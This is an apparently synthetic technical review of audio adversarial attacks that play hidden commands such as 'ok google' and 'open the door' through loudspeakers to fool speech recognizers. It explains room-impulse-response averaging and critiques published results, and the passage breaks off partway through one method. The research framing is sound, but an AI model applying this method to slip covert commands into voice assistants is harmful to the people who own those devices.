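# Audio adversarial examples optimized over many room impulse responses

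## Why playback breaks audio attacks, and how averaging over rooms helps

An audio adversarial example is a recording to which an attacker has added a small signal, called the perturbation, so that a speech recognizer (a program that turns speech into text) outputs something other than what a listener hears. A targeted attack must produce one text fixed in advance, while an untargeted attack only has to cause errors. Most research on playback concerns targeted attacks by a white-box attacker, who knows the recognizer's parameters and can compute gradients through it.

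Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recognizer. Their attack produced every target text when DeepSpeech received the audio as a file, but failed over the air, when a loudspeaker played the file into a microphone. Phones and voice assistants listen through microphones, so an attack that works only on files can't ordinarily reach them. The usual remedy is to compute the perturbation against many simulated or recorded rooms at once, in the hope that it will also work in an unseen room, one that played no part in computing, tuning or selecting it.

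### From sound to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers. DeepSpeech reads 16,000 of them per second, so a four-second clip gives an attacker 64,000 values to change. Before looking for words, recognizers of this type cut the list into short frames and describe each frame by its spectrum, meaning how much energy it holds at different frequencies. DeepSpeech produces 50 frames per second and summarizes each one with the mel-frequency cepstrum, a compact description of the spectrum on a scale modelled on human hearing. *IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) attacks Kaldi, an open-source toolkit that typically uses 20 ms frames that overlap by 10 ms. Kaldi takes a Fourier transform of each frame and keeps the logarithm of the magnitudes.

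A neural network then processes the frames. DeepSpeech uses a recurrent network, which carries a state from one frame to the next. For each frame, it outputs a probability for each letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder turns these probabilities into text. Because a spoken letter may last several frames, the decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so h, h, e, l, blank, l, o becomes "hello". Greedy decoding picks the most likely symbol in each frame and then applies these two steps. Beam search keeps several candidate sequences and chooses the most likely text among them.

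Other recognizers divide the work differently. Kaldi's network outputs probabilities for phones, the individual sounds of a language, and a Viterbi search then uses a language model to help find the most likely path through them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) attacked Lingvo, in which one network encodes the spectra and a second writes out the transcription. In all three recognizers, everything from the raw samples to the output probabilities is a differentiable function, so an attacker can use ordinary backpropagation to compute how each sample affects the probability of any chosen text.

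### Finding a perturbation by gradient descent

Write $x$ for the recording, $\delta$ for the perturbation, $t$ for the target text and $f$ for the recognizer up to its probabilities. The attacker needs a loss $\ell$ that is small when $f$ gives $t$ a high probability. For DeepSpeech this is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, the same one that trains the network:

$$\ell(f(x),t) = -\log \sum_{\pi \to t}\; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

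Here $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$, and the sum runs over every frame sequence $\pi$ that reduces to $t$. There are an enormous number of these sequences, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently. To attack Kaldi, Schönherr and colleagues first use forced alignment to work out which phone of the target text should fall in which frame, and then use a cross-entropy loss on those phones.

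The attack solves

$$\min_\delta\; \ell(f(x+\delta),t)+\alpha\|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ caps the size of the perturbation and $\alpha$, which may be zero, sets how strongly the optimizer prefers a quiet one. The procedure starts from $\delta=0$. It runs the recognizer, computes the loss, backpropagates to get the derivative with respect to each audio sample, moves every sample a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the cap. After some hundreds or thousands of rounds the target text appears. The attacker then lowers the cap and carries on, until the optimizer can find no quieter solution.

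Minimizing the perturbation makes it hard to hear but also fragile. The search ends close to the boundary of the region where the recognizer outputs the target phrase $t$, so a small change in almost any direction can move the input out of that region. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too weak to disrupt recognition of ordinary recordings was enough to undo their attack.

### How researchers score an attack

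The word error rate (WER) compares the recognizer's output with a reference text. It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words and divides by the length of the reference:

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

For a targeted attack, WER is measured against the attacker's target text, so a low WER means the attack worked. The success rate is stricter because it counts only trials where the output matches the target exactly. If the target is "please open the door" and the recognizer outputs "please open a door", the WER is 25% and the trial is a failure.

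The definition of a trial varies between papers. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, played each file ten times and reported the share of plays that succeeded. Qin and colleagues counted distinct recordings. Schönherr and colleagues played each example five times and reported how many examples Kaldi could transcribe without error, which seems to mean in at least one of the plays. A 50% rate for a file in Yakura and Sakuma's test means that it worked in half its plays, while the same rate in Schönherr and colleagues' test could mean that half the examples each worked in only one of five plays.

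Loudness also has its measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in which the perturbation plays the part of the noise:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{P_\delta}$$

$P_x$ and $P_\delta$ are the average powers of the recording and the perturbation. At 20 dB the perturbation has a hundredth of the recording's power, and at 0 dB their powers are equal. Schönherr and colleagues use segmental SNR, which is the average of the SNRs in decibels of short segments. It gives different numbers from the plain SNR for the same file, so the two are not directly comparable.

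### What a room does to a sound

When a loudspeaker emits a single click, the microphone receives the click itself, then a few separate echoes from the nearest surfaces, then a dense tail of weaker echoes. This received signal is the room impulse response (RIR), $h$. It depends on the positions of both the loudspeaker and the microphone, so a room has one RIR for each pair of positions.

Any recording is a string of clicks of different heights, one per sample, and each of them sets off its own copy of the RIR. Adding up the copies gives the convolution of the recording with the RIR:

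$$(x*h)(n)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}h(m)\,x(n-m)$$

$M$ is the length of the RIR in samples. The microphone receives a sum of delayed copies of the recording, with the copy delayed by $m$ samples weighted by $h(m)$. Convolution is linear, so $(x+\delta)*h = x*h+\delta*h$, which means the room filters the recording and the perturbation in the same way. In the frequency domain, convolution is multiplication, so the room scales each frequency by its own factor and shifts its phase.

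The reverberation time, T60, measures the length of the tail as the time sound in the room takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its initial power. With a T60 of 0.4 seconds, sound from one 20 ms frame is still decaying twenty frames later. A recognizer in such a room therefore receives each frame's spectrum mixed with the remains of earlier frames.

An attacker can record RIRs in real rooms (measured RIRs) or compute them (simulated RIRs). The standard way to compute them is the image-source method, which dates from Allen and Berkley's 1979 paper *Image method for efficiently simulating small-room acoustics*. The paper describes a program for box-shaped rooms. A sound that bounces off a flat wall reaches the microphone as if it had come straight from a mirror image of the loudspeaker behind that wall. Six walls give six mirror images, each of which has its own mirror images, so the imaginary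 loudspeakers form a regular lattice in all directions. They all click at the same moment, and each adds one pulse to the RIR. The pulse's delay depends on the imaginary loudspeaker's distance, and its strength depends on that distance and on how many walls the sound has bounced off.

Scheibler, Bezzam and Dokmanić (2017), in *Pyroomacoustics*, a Python package for room simulation, write the sum in a form equivalent to this:

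$$h(n)=\sum_{s}\frac{(1-a)^{g(s)}}{4\pi d_s}\;u\!\left(n-\frac{F\,d_s}{c}\right)$$

The sum runs over the real loudspeaker and its images $s$. Here $d_s$ is the distance from $s$ to the microphone, $g(s)$ is the number of reflections, $a$ is the share of the amplitude that a wall absorbs, $F$ is the sampling rate, $c$ is the speed of sound, and $u$ is a short pulse representing one click. Strength is inversely proportional to distance, and the delay is $d_s/c$.

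Schönherr and colleagues list ten inputs to the method: three room dimensions, three coordinates for the source, three for the microphone, and the reverberation time, T60. In place of T60, Allen and Berkley's program takes a reflection coefficient for each of the room's six surfaces. The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable, because the reverberation times of Allen and Berkley's simulated rooms agreed well with Eyring's formula, a standard way to estimate reverberation time from a room's size and the absorption of its walls. Computing time rises steeply with the length of the response. For a room of 10 by 15 by 12.5 feet, Allen and Berkley needed 585 images to cover the first 64 ms and 37,500 to cover 256 ms. The result is exact only for perfectly rigid walls, and the basic method ignores some effects, such as real surfaces absorbing some frequencies more than others.

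### One echo, two positions

An example with a single echo shows what goes wrong. Suppose a loudspeaker is 1.7 m from a microphone, a hard wall is 0.85 m behind the microphone, and no other surface reflects sound. The direct sound travels 1.7 m and the reflected sound travels 3.4 m, so the reflection arrives at half the amplitude and, at 340 m per second, 5 ms late.

Take a tone of 500 Hz, which completes a cycle every 2 ms. Five milliseconds is two and a half cycles, and the echo therefore arrives upside down relative to the direct sound. The two partly cancel, leaving 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of the direct amplitude, a cut of 6.0 dB. Now move the loudspeaker and the microphone together 17 cm away from the wall. The direct path stays the same and the echo's path grows by 34 cm, which adds about 1 ms. Six milliseconds is exactly three cycles, so the echo now arrives in step and reinforces the direct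 sound: 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, a boost of 3.5 dB. (The longer path also weakens the echo a little, and counting that brings the boost down to about 3.3 dB.)

For an echo of relative amplitude $b$ and delay $\tau$, the gain at frequency $f$ follows from

$$|H(f)|^2 = 1+b^2+2b\cos(2\pi f\tau)$$

which gives a spectrum with evenly spaced peaks and notches, like the teeth of a comb. Moving the equipment changes the spacing of the teeth, and frequencies close to one another can move in opposite directions:

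| Frequency | Echo 5 ms late | Echo 6 ms late | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Hz | +3.5 dB | −3.6 dB | −7.1 dB |
| 500 Hz | −6.0 dB | +3.5 dB | +9.5 dB |
| 600 Hz | +3.5 dB | −3.6 dB | −7.1 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | +3.5 dB | +3.5 dB | 0 dB |

If an attacker optimizes for the first position alone, the optimizer will compensate for the echo there. The perturbation will carry 6 dB more than the target text needs at 500 Hz and 3.5 dB less at 400 and 600 Hz. At the second position this compensation is wrong everywhere except near 1,000 Hz. The 500 Hz part arrives at three times the intended amplitude, and the 400 and 600 Hz parts arrive at less than half of theirs. A perturbation computed for the bare file assumes no echo and is wrong at both positions. At higher frequencies, smaller movements cause the same mismatch. At 2,000 Hz half a wavelength is 8.5 cm, so a shift of about 4 cm relative to the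 wall turns a notch into a peak.

The room filters the recording and the perturbation in the same way, so their relative strength at each frequency stays the same and the perturbation is not drowned out. But the filter changes the spectrum of their sum, and therefore the features that the network receives. Ordinary speech changes in the same way but is usually still recognized because, unlike an adversarial example, it is not at the edge of what the recognizer will accept.

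Qin and colleagues measured how reverberation in simulated rooms affected attacks and ordinary speech on Lingvo in 2019. The success rate of perturbations computed for the file alone fell from 100% to 0%, while the WER for unaltered speech rose from 4.47% to 15.42%. Comparing these figures makes ordinary speech look somewhat better than it should, because WER is measured word by word and attack success is all-or-nothing. The share of unaltered sentences that Lingvo transcribed perfectly fell from 58.6% to 31.4%, so about half of the perfect transcriptions survived reverberation, compared with none of the attacks.

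Playback also changes where the frame boundaries fall in the sound, because a recognizer listening through a microphone starts its first frame at an arbitrary moment. The optimized perturbation can come to depend on one alignment, just as it can on one echo. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) and *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) both address this by shifting the audio by a random amount during optimization.

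### Optimizing for the average room

Since the attacker cannot know the RIR in advance, the natural step is to stop optimizing for any particular one. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the loss on the file with the average loss over RIRs drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{H}$:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\,\ell\big(f((x+\delta)*h),\,t\big)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

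The distribution may be a range of simulated rooms, with the ten inputs drawn at random, or a collection of recordings. Nobody can compute the expectation exactly, but a sample is enough. The distribution of rooms does not depend on $\delta$, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and $K$ randomly drawn RIRs give an unbiased estimate of it:

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_{h}[\ell]\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta\,\ell\big(f((x+\delta)*h_k),\,t\big)$$

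Each term requires a gradient through a convolution, and this turns out to be simple. Let $y=(x+\delta)*h$ be the simulated microphone signal and let $g(n)=\partial\ell/\partial y(n)$ be the gradient that backpropagation delivers at the recognizer's input. The sample $\delta(m)$ contributes to $y(n)$ with weight $h(n-m)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\delta(m)}=\sum_n g(n)\,h(n-m)$$

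This is the correlation of $g$ with the RIR. Because a room spreads each sample over later times, the correlation combines the gradient from all those times in the backward pass to get the gradient for the original sample. Schönherr and colleagues simulate the room with an extra first layer in Kaldi's network, which they remove for playback, when the real room replaces it.

At 16,000 samples per second, the echo delays of 5 ms and 6 ms in the example are 80 and 96 samples. With the direct sound scaled to 1, the gradient for sample $m$ is $g(m)+0.5\,g(m+80)$ at the first position and $g(m)+0.5\,g(m+96)$ at the second. At 500 Hz, the two terms partly cancel at the first position and add at the second, so the same change in the perturbation has half its echo-free effect on the microphone signal at the first position and one and a half times that effect at the second. EOT averages the two gradients,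 so changes that lower the loss at both positions add up over many steps, while changes that help at one and hurt at the other tend to cancel. The optimizer gradually moves toward perturbations that depend less on where the equipment stands.

The method comes from work on images. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, averaged the loss over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise to make objects that would fool an image classifier from any angle. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that the InceptionV3 classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. It labelled a baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59. They modelled rendering as a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and convolution with an RIR is also a linear map, so the idea carries over to sound with little change. They also noted that a wider range of transformations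 usually requires a larger perturbation, which applies to sound too.

A perturbation can have a low average loss and still fail in some rooms, for example when its loss is tiny in nine rooms and large in the tenth. The audio attacks therefore also test whether the recognizer outputs the target text, and they differ widely in how strict that test is.

### One room, a few rooms, or all of them

The same objective leaves open how many RIRs should go into each step of gradient descent. Published attacks range from one to more than 700:

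| Attack | Recognizer | RIRs per gradient step | Test during optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | Lingvo | 1, redrawn every step | One random room at first, later all of 10 |
| Schönherr and colleagues, 2020 | Kaldi | 1, redrawn every 10 steps | One simulated room |
| Ettenhofer and colleagues, 2023 | SpeechBrain | 8, newly generated every step | Keeps versions that work in most of the 8 |
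| Protopopov, 2026 | Wav2Vec 2.0 | Over 700, the same every step | All of them, every 10 steps |

To attack DeepSpeech, Yakura and Sakuma approximated the expectation with a small, fixed number of room impulse responses sampled at random from a recorded collection.

With one room per step, each update takes little computation but is noisy. It lowers the loss in the room just drawn but may well raise it in others, so the method relies on thousands of small steps to average out these errors. Schönherr and colleagues draw up to 2,000 RIRs and take ten steps with each, for up to 20,000 steps in total. Averaging over a batch of eight independent draws reduces the random error of the gradient by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight, for roughly eight times the computation. Ettenhofer and colleagues use eight new RIRs at every step, or 40,000 over the minimum of 5,000 steps. They can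 do this because a neural network called FAST-RIR generates the RIRs from the room's properties and the two positions. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views for their 3D objects but reused up to 80% of them from one step to the next, because new views took a lot of computation.

Protopopov's version has no sampling error from step to step because every iteration passes the audio through all of the simulated rooms and backpropagates through the summed loss. This is slow. Running 10,000 iterations took just over two days on one GPU, or about 17 seconds each, and required at least seven million passes through the recognizer. The same number of passes would be enough for about 875,000 steps with batches of eight.

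A full sum is exact only for the rooms in the set, though, and the set is itself a sample. If the optimizer uses the same RIRs at every step, the perturbation can come to depend on their peculiarities, much as a perturbation computed for one position depends on a single echo. Ettenhofer and colleagues tested this with the target "please open the door" and simulated playback. Perturbations computed with newly generated RIRs produced the exact target in 86% of trials, compared with 46% for a fixed pool of 128 RIRs from different rooms and 18% for a pool of 32. The paper describes the pooled runs as drawing one RIR per iteration, so a smaller batch may explain part of the gap between pooled and new RIRs, but it can't explain the gap between the two pools. These results don't show whether 700 rooms are enough to avoid the problem.

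The same experiment included pools of RIRs from a single room, where only the loudspeaker and microphone positions changed. These did about as well as the pools drawn from many rooms, with 48% against 46% for 128 RIRs and 14% against 18% for 32. Ettenhofer and colleagues take this as a sign that relative position may matter substantially more than the room's specifications. The echo example also suggests this, since 17 cm was enough even though the room stayed the same.

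## Yakura and Sakuma (2018): recorded rooms, a band-pass filter and noise

To cover many rooms, an attacker can use RIRs that acoustics researchers have already recorded. Yakura and Sakuma did this to attack DeepSpeech, in a paper they posted in 2018 and published in final form in August 2019. They believed theirs was the first attack to work over the air on a recognizer with a recurrent network. Yuan and colleagues had already used a 2018 attack called CommanderSong to get commands hidden in songs into Kaldi through a loudspeaker. But CommanderSong computes its perturbation frame by frame, which doesn't work on a recurrent network.

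Yakura and Sakuma extended Carlini and Wagner's attack with a filter on the perturbation, an average over measured room impulse responses, and random noise.

### Building the objective

Let $B$ be a band-pass filter that lets through frequencies from 1,000 to 4,000 Hz and removes the rest. With the filter alone, the attack solves

$$\min_\delta\; \ell\big(f(x+B(\delta)),\,t\big)+\alpha\|\delta\|$$

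Only the perturbation passes through $B$, so the music keeps its full range. Yakura and Sakuma justify the filter by arguing that manufacturers design loudspeakers and microphones for human hearing, roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz, so any part of the perturbation outside that range would disappear during playback.

This explains why an attacker might want a filter, but Yakura and Sakuma chose such a narrow band because they had observed less distortion there. At 16,000 samples per second, DeepSpeech's input can't contain anything above 8,000 Hz, so a filter based on the limits of hearing would remove only frequencies below 20 Hz. Theirs removes five eighths of the available range. Protopopov's 2026 attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 instead simulates the equipment, applying a typical device's frequency response once before the simulated room and once after it.

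During optimization, the gradient also passes back through the filter. Energy outside the band can't lower the recognition loss, and the penalty $\alpha\|\delta\|$ discourages it. A drawback of the restriction is that the perturbation can't alter anything below 1,000 Hz, where much of the energy of spoken vowels lies, so it has to produce the target phrase using only the upper part of the speech range.

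The second addition is the average over rooms:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\Big[\ell\big(f((x+B(\delta))*h),\,t\big)\Big]+\alpha\|\delta\|$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a set of 615 measured RIRs from five databases, which other researchers had built mainly to study dereverberation (removing echoes from recordings). A measured RIR includes the effects of furniture and uneven walls, which the basic image-source method leaves out. It also includes the frequency response of the loudspeaker and microphone used to measure it, which may differ from that of the attacker's equipment.

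Yakura and Sakuma applied the loudness penalty to $\delta$ itself, before any room acts on it, so the penalty is the same for every RIR. For images, Athalye and colleagues instead penalized the difference between the original and altered objects after the transformation, as a camera would see it. The equivalent for sound would be to penalize the size of $B(\delta)*h$, the perturbation as it arrives at the microphone.

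The third addition is white Gaussian noise $w$, an independent random number added to every sample, with equal average power at all frequencies:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H},\;w\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\Big[\ell\big(f((x+B(\delta))*h+w),\,t\big)\Big]+\alpha\|\delta\|$$

The noise stands for whatever the microphone picks up besides the file, and for the hiss of the recording equipment. It also changes which solutions the optimizer prefers. Write $L(y)$ for the loss when the recognizer receives the signal $y$. If the noise is weak, a second-order expansion gives

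$$\mathbb{E}_w[L(y+w)]\;\approx\;L(y)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_n\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial y(n)^2}$$

The first-order term vanishes because the noise has zero mean. The remaining sum measures how sharply the loss curves around $y$. It is large when $y$ is in a narrow valley, where a small change in any direction raises the loss steeply. Minimizing the average loss therefore favors wide valleys, which counters the fragility of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations.

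Playback equipment also produces thermal noise, which the room filters along with the music. A fuller model would add noise both before and after the room's filtering, $(x+B(\delta)+w_1)*h+w_2$. Yakura and Sakuma acknowledge this but left out $w_1$ because optimization was easier without it and the resulting files were robust enough in their trials. The omission probably matters little, because Gaussian noise filtered by a room is still Gaussian, though its spectrum is no longer flat, and optimizing with $w_2$ already makes the perturbation robust to noise at every frequency.

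### Six files in a meeting room

Yakura and Sakuma tested four-second clips from two recordings. The first was Bach's Cello Suite No. 1, which Carlini and Wagner had used. The second was Owl City's "To the Sky", which has singing and came from the CommanderSong samples. The target phrases were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google".

Yakura and Sakuma played the files in a meeting room through a small portable loudspeaker about 0.5 m from the microphone. In a second setup, they broadcast the files by FM to a portable radio in the same room and recorded its output. The radio setup tests an attack that could reach many devices at once, and it also adds a second loudspeaker, the radio's own. They played each file ten times in each setup and gave the recordings to DeepSpeech.

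For all six pairs of clip and phrase they obtained a file that produced the exact target in all ten plays through the loudspeaker and all ten through the radio. They also reported the quietest version of each file that worked in at least half the plays in both setups:

| Clip and target phrase | SNR of the file that always worked | Perturbation power as a share of the music's | SNR of the quieter version | Its success rate, loudspeaker / radio |
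|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach, "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 12% | 11.9 dB | 60% / 50% |
| Bach, "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 30% | 6.6 dB | 60% / 60% |
| Bach, "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 95% | 4.2 dB | 80% / 70% |
| Owl City, "hello world" | 11.8 dB | 7% | 12.2 dB | 70% / 50% |
| Owl City, "open the door" | 13.4 dB | 5% | 14.6 dB | 90% / 100% |
| Owl City, "ok google" | 2.6 dB | 55% | 8.7 dB | 90% / 70% |

In the hardest case, the perturbation has almost as much power as the cello. Its power relative to the music is about 21 times higher than in the easiest case. In a listening test with 25 people per file, nobody made out a target phrase, but 32% to 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal, depending on the file.

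"Ok google" needed the loudest perturbation with both clips. In an earlier draft, Yakura and Sakuma had failed to produce it. After 10,000 iterations, at an SNR of 7.5 dB, DeepSpeech was still mostly transcribing "oh good". They blamed DeepSpeech's language model, which favors common words: "google" appeared 23 times in the training data and "good" 2,367 times. They succeeded in the final version by using a louder perturbation. For "open the door" over Bach, the SNR rose from −2.7 dB in the draft to 5.3 dB in the final version, so the final perturbation had less than a sixth of the earlier one's power. The draft explains why Qin and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that one of these perturbations was larger than the original audio, which was true of the −2.7 dB file but isn't true of any of the six final files.

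Yakura and Sakuma compare their SNRs with CommanderSong's, which were all below 2.0 dB, and conclude that their attack needs less perturbation against a more complex recognizer. All three of their files based on the same Owl City song are above 2.0 dB, though "ok google" only barely. But the two attacks targeted different recognizers, so the higher SNRs could come from a better method or an easier target.

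Yakura and Sakuma write that the Bach files had the larger SNR in all cases, but their results show that the Owl City files had the larger SNR for every phrase, both for the files that always worked and for the quieter versions. The error is in both the preprint and the published paper. It is probably a slip of wording, because their explanation fits the results. They suggest that Owl City's singing already contains speech sounds that help to form the target phrase, so the perturbation has less to add.

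Another possible explanation is that the pop song is louder than the solo cello, since a perturbation of fixed strength has a higher SNR in a louder recording. Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) gave this reason when they found that music hid the perturbations of *Metamorph*, another attack on DeepSpeech, better than speech did. But a difference in loudness alone would produce about the same SNR gap for every phrase, and the gaps are 2.5 dB for "hello world", 8.1 dB for "open the door" and 2.4 dB for "ok google". Some interaction between the phrase and the music seems necessary to explain the 8.1 dB gap.

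Letting the attack fail half the time doesn't always make it much quieter. Yakura and Sakuma write that a 50% success rate required "much less perturbation" in all cases. For "ok google", the reduction was substantial, at 4.0 dB with Bach and 6.1 dB with Owl City. For the other four files it was between 0.4 and 2.6 dB, and 0.4 dB is less than 10% in power.

The phrases are only two or three words long. "Open the door" has 13 characters including spaces, and DeepSpeech produces about 200 frames for a four-second clip, so most frames don't have to add a new letter. Qin and colleagues describe the attack as highly effective on such phrases but not on full sentences, which Carlini and Wagner had targeted by feeding audio files directly to the model. Yakura and Sakuma did not test full sentences.

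The short distance also made the task easier. In the earlier example with a single echo, the gain at one frequency could differ by 9.5 dB between two positions. With the loudspeaker 0.5 m from the microphone instead of 1.7 m, the echo would have only 23% of the direct amplitude, and that difference would shrink to about 4 dB. Chen and colleagues likewise measured direct sound much stronger than the reflections at 0.5 m in an office, a corridor and a home. At this distance, a perturbation mainly has to work despite the effects of the equipment and moderate echoes.

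### Which of the three techniques did the work

To separate the effects of the three techniques, Yakura and Sakuma tried every combination of them on "hello world", using both clips but only the loudspeaker. No technique worked alone, and the only pair that produced a working file was the filter with noise. That pair needed an SNR of −4.2 dB for Bach and −3.8 dB for Owl City, compared with 9.3 and 11.8 dB for the full method.

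The gaps are 13.5 and 15.6 dB. As power ratios they are

$$10^{13.5/10}\approx 22\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15.6/10}\approx 36$$

so without RIRs the perturbation needed about 22 times as much power for Bach and 36 times as much for Owl City. It was then about two and a half times as powerful as the music itself.

These ratios may be too low. The SNRs for the full method come from files that worked in all twenty plays. For the partial combinations, Yakura and Sakuma looked for a file that DeepSpeech recognized as the target phrase through the loudspeaker, but give no success rate. If they accepted files that worked only some of the time, the fairer comparison is with the quieter versions of the full attack, at 11.9 and 12.2 dB. The ratio would then be about 40 for both clips.

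The smoothing effect of the noise may explain why it can partly replace RIRs. Echoes make the microphone signal differ from the original file, and a perturbation that tolerates large enough changes in every direction will also tolerate echoes. But it has to be louder than one optimized by averaging over RIRs, which only needs to tolerate the changes that rooms produce. The effect should be easiest to see at short distances, where echoes are weak, so the result gives little reason to think that noise could replace RIRs across a large room.

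A likely reason for the failure without noise during optimization is that optimization can succeed on average over a limited set of RIRs and still leave the signal close to the boundary of the region where DeepSpeech outputs the target phrase. Background noise and any difference between those RIRs and the real room can then push the signal out of that region.

It's harder to explain why RIRs with noise failed without the filter. The optimizer could still find a perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, but nothing pushes it to stay in that band if the RIRs were measured with better equipment than the attacker's loudspeaker. The perturbation may then rely on frequencies that the loudspeaker reproduces badly. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that the filter seems to be essential, given the limits of physical devices.

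That conclusion may hold only for Yakura and Sakuma's equipment. The first stage of Chen and colleagues' attack averaged the loss over 370 measured RIRs from four of the same five databases, without a band-pass filter or added noise. Its files worked every time at 0.5 to 1 m. Chen and colleagues used a high-end loudspeaker with a relatively flat frequency response, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the recordings and the penalty on loudness, so the loudspeaker is only one possible explanation for the different results.

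The ablation used only two clips and one phrase, "hello world", which the authors chose because it was relatively easy. The results show a failed combination only as a dash, so readers can't tell how close DeepSpeech's transcription came to the phrase.

### How the authors chose the files

Yakura and Sakuma tested only three phrases because each took so long. For every pair of clip and phrase, they played 500 intermediate versions of the file ten times each, pausing several seconds between plays. This took more than 18 uninterrupted hours per pair in a quiet room. The six pairs took 30,000 plays and more than 108 hours in total.

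Unlike in Carlini and Wagner's procedure, the perturbation grew louder as optimization went on, while DeepSpeech's transcriptions came closer to the target. The early versions were too quiet to work. By playing all the intermediate versions, Yakura and Sakuma could find the point at which a file became just loud enough to work in that room, with that equipment and at that distance.

Choosing a winner in this way tends to flatter it. Suppose that a version has a true success rate of 90%. The chance that it works in ten loudspeaker plays and ten radio plays is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If ten such versions go through the test, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score is

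$$1-(1-0.9^{20})^{10}\approx 73\%$$

This assumes that the plays and the versions are independent, which is a simplification. Requiring twenty successes keeps the effect small, because a version with a true success rate of 80% would pass only about once in 87 tries. The selected files were therefore probably good, but some of the 100% figures may be a little high and the matching SNRs may be a little too favorable. Testing each chosen file on a new set of plays would have settled this, but the paper describes no such test.

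A more serious objection, from Schönherr and colleagues, is that the attacker needs physical access to the room to play the audio there during optimization. They write that this makes the attack very time-consuming and ties it to "one very specific room setup", and that Yakura and Sakuma did not test varying room conditions. Chen and colleagues, however, describe the same attack as using channel measurements "collected at other places".

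Each description is right about a different part of the procedure. The gradients came entirely from the 615 database RIRs, and the equations contain no measurement of the meeting room, so an attacker could run the whole optimization without entering it. But the results come from files that Yakura and Sakuma picked by playing hundreds of candidates in the room where they measured success. Schönherr and colleagues are therefore right that the published success rates depend on access to the room, although their wording makes playback sound like part of the computation rather than the selection.

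The meeting room was therefore not an unseen room, even though its RIR was not used to compute the perturbation. Playing the audio ten times reduces the effect of random variation between plays, so it measures how repeatable the attack is in that setup. The repeated plays don't show what would happen if someone moved the loudspeaker across the table or into another building.

An attacker without access to the target room would have to guess when to stop the optimization. They could take a late, loud version and hope that the extra power makes up for the difference between rooms, or select a file in their own room and use it elsewhere. Yakura and Sakuma don't report results for either option, so the SNRs in their table are best read as the levels the attack needed when they could tune the loudness on site.

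The same first stage of Chen and colleagues' attack provides the best evidence on whether database RIRs are enough. They recorded no RIRs in the office where they tested it, and they played every file 100 times at each location. The perfect results at 0.5 to 1 m suggest that Yakura and Sakuma's basic approach could have worked at the distance they used without measuring the room. However, the success rate fell to about 60% at 2 m, and no file produced the full target phrase beyond 2 m.

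## Qin and colleagues (2019): full sentences in simulated rooms only

Yakura and Sakuma hid phrases of two or three words and played them in one real room. A few months later, in March 2019, Qin and colleagues posted an attack that hid whole sentences, but they tested it only in simulated rooms. They attacked Lingvo, then a state-of-the-art recognizer, which was trained on a collection of audiobook readings called LibriSpeech.

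The recordings and target sentences came from LibriSpeech's test set. Each target was about as long as the sentence it replaced, because Qin and colleagues thought it unrealistic to fit twenty words into a clip of ten words. In one pairing, a 24-word sentence about a woman's duties becomes a 16-word one that begins "old will is a fine fellow", and matching all sixteen words exactly is a much stricter test than matching "ok google".

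### What the attacker knows about the room

The attacker in this threat model has full access to Lingvo but doesn't know which room the file will play in, only the distribution that room is drawn from. Each draw sets the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. The image-source method then gives the RIR.

This attacker needs less than Yakura and Sakuma, who chose their files by playing hundreds of candidates in the test room. But knowing the distribution of rooms is still a strong assumption. It holds exactly in a simulation, where the same program generates the rooms for both optimization and testing. A real attacker would have to guess the range of likely rooms and rely on the program to model each one correctly.

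Qin and colleagues don't give the ranges they used for room size, distance or reverberation time, so it's unclear how varied their rooms were. But the echoes were strong enough to impair recognition, since Lingvo's WER for ordinary speech more than tripled in the simulated rooms.

### Shrinking the limit, then raising it

The optimization first searches for a small perturbation that works in at least one room. The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the largest single sample of the perturbation and starts at 2,000. That number makes sense only for 16-bit audio, whose samples run from −32,768 to 32,767, so the starting limit is about 6% of full scale. Each of the optimizer's 2,000 steps uses the gradient from one random room. The optimizer gradually lowers the limit when it succeeds, which means that Lingvo outputs the target sentence in a single random room.

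The schedule for lowering the limit follows Carlini and Wagner. In the version of the attack that doesn't simulate rooms, the optimizer checks every ten steps whether the attack succeeds, and each success cuts the limit by at least a fifth. Ten successes would lower it from 2,000 to about 215 or lower.

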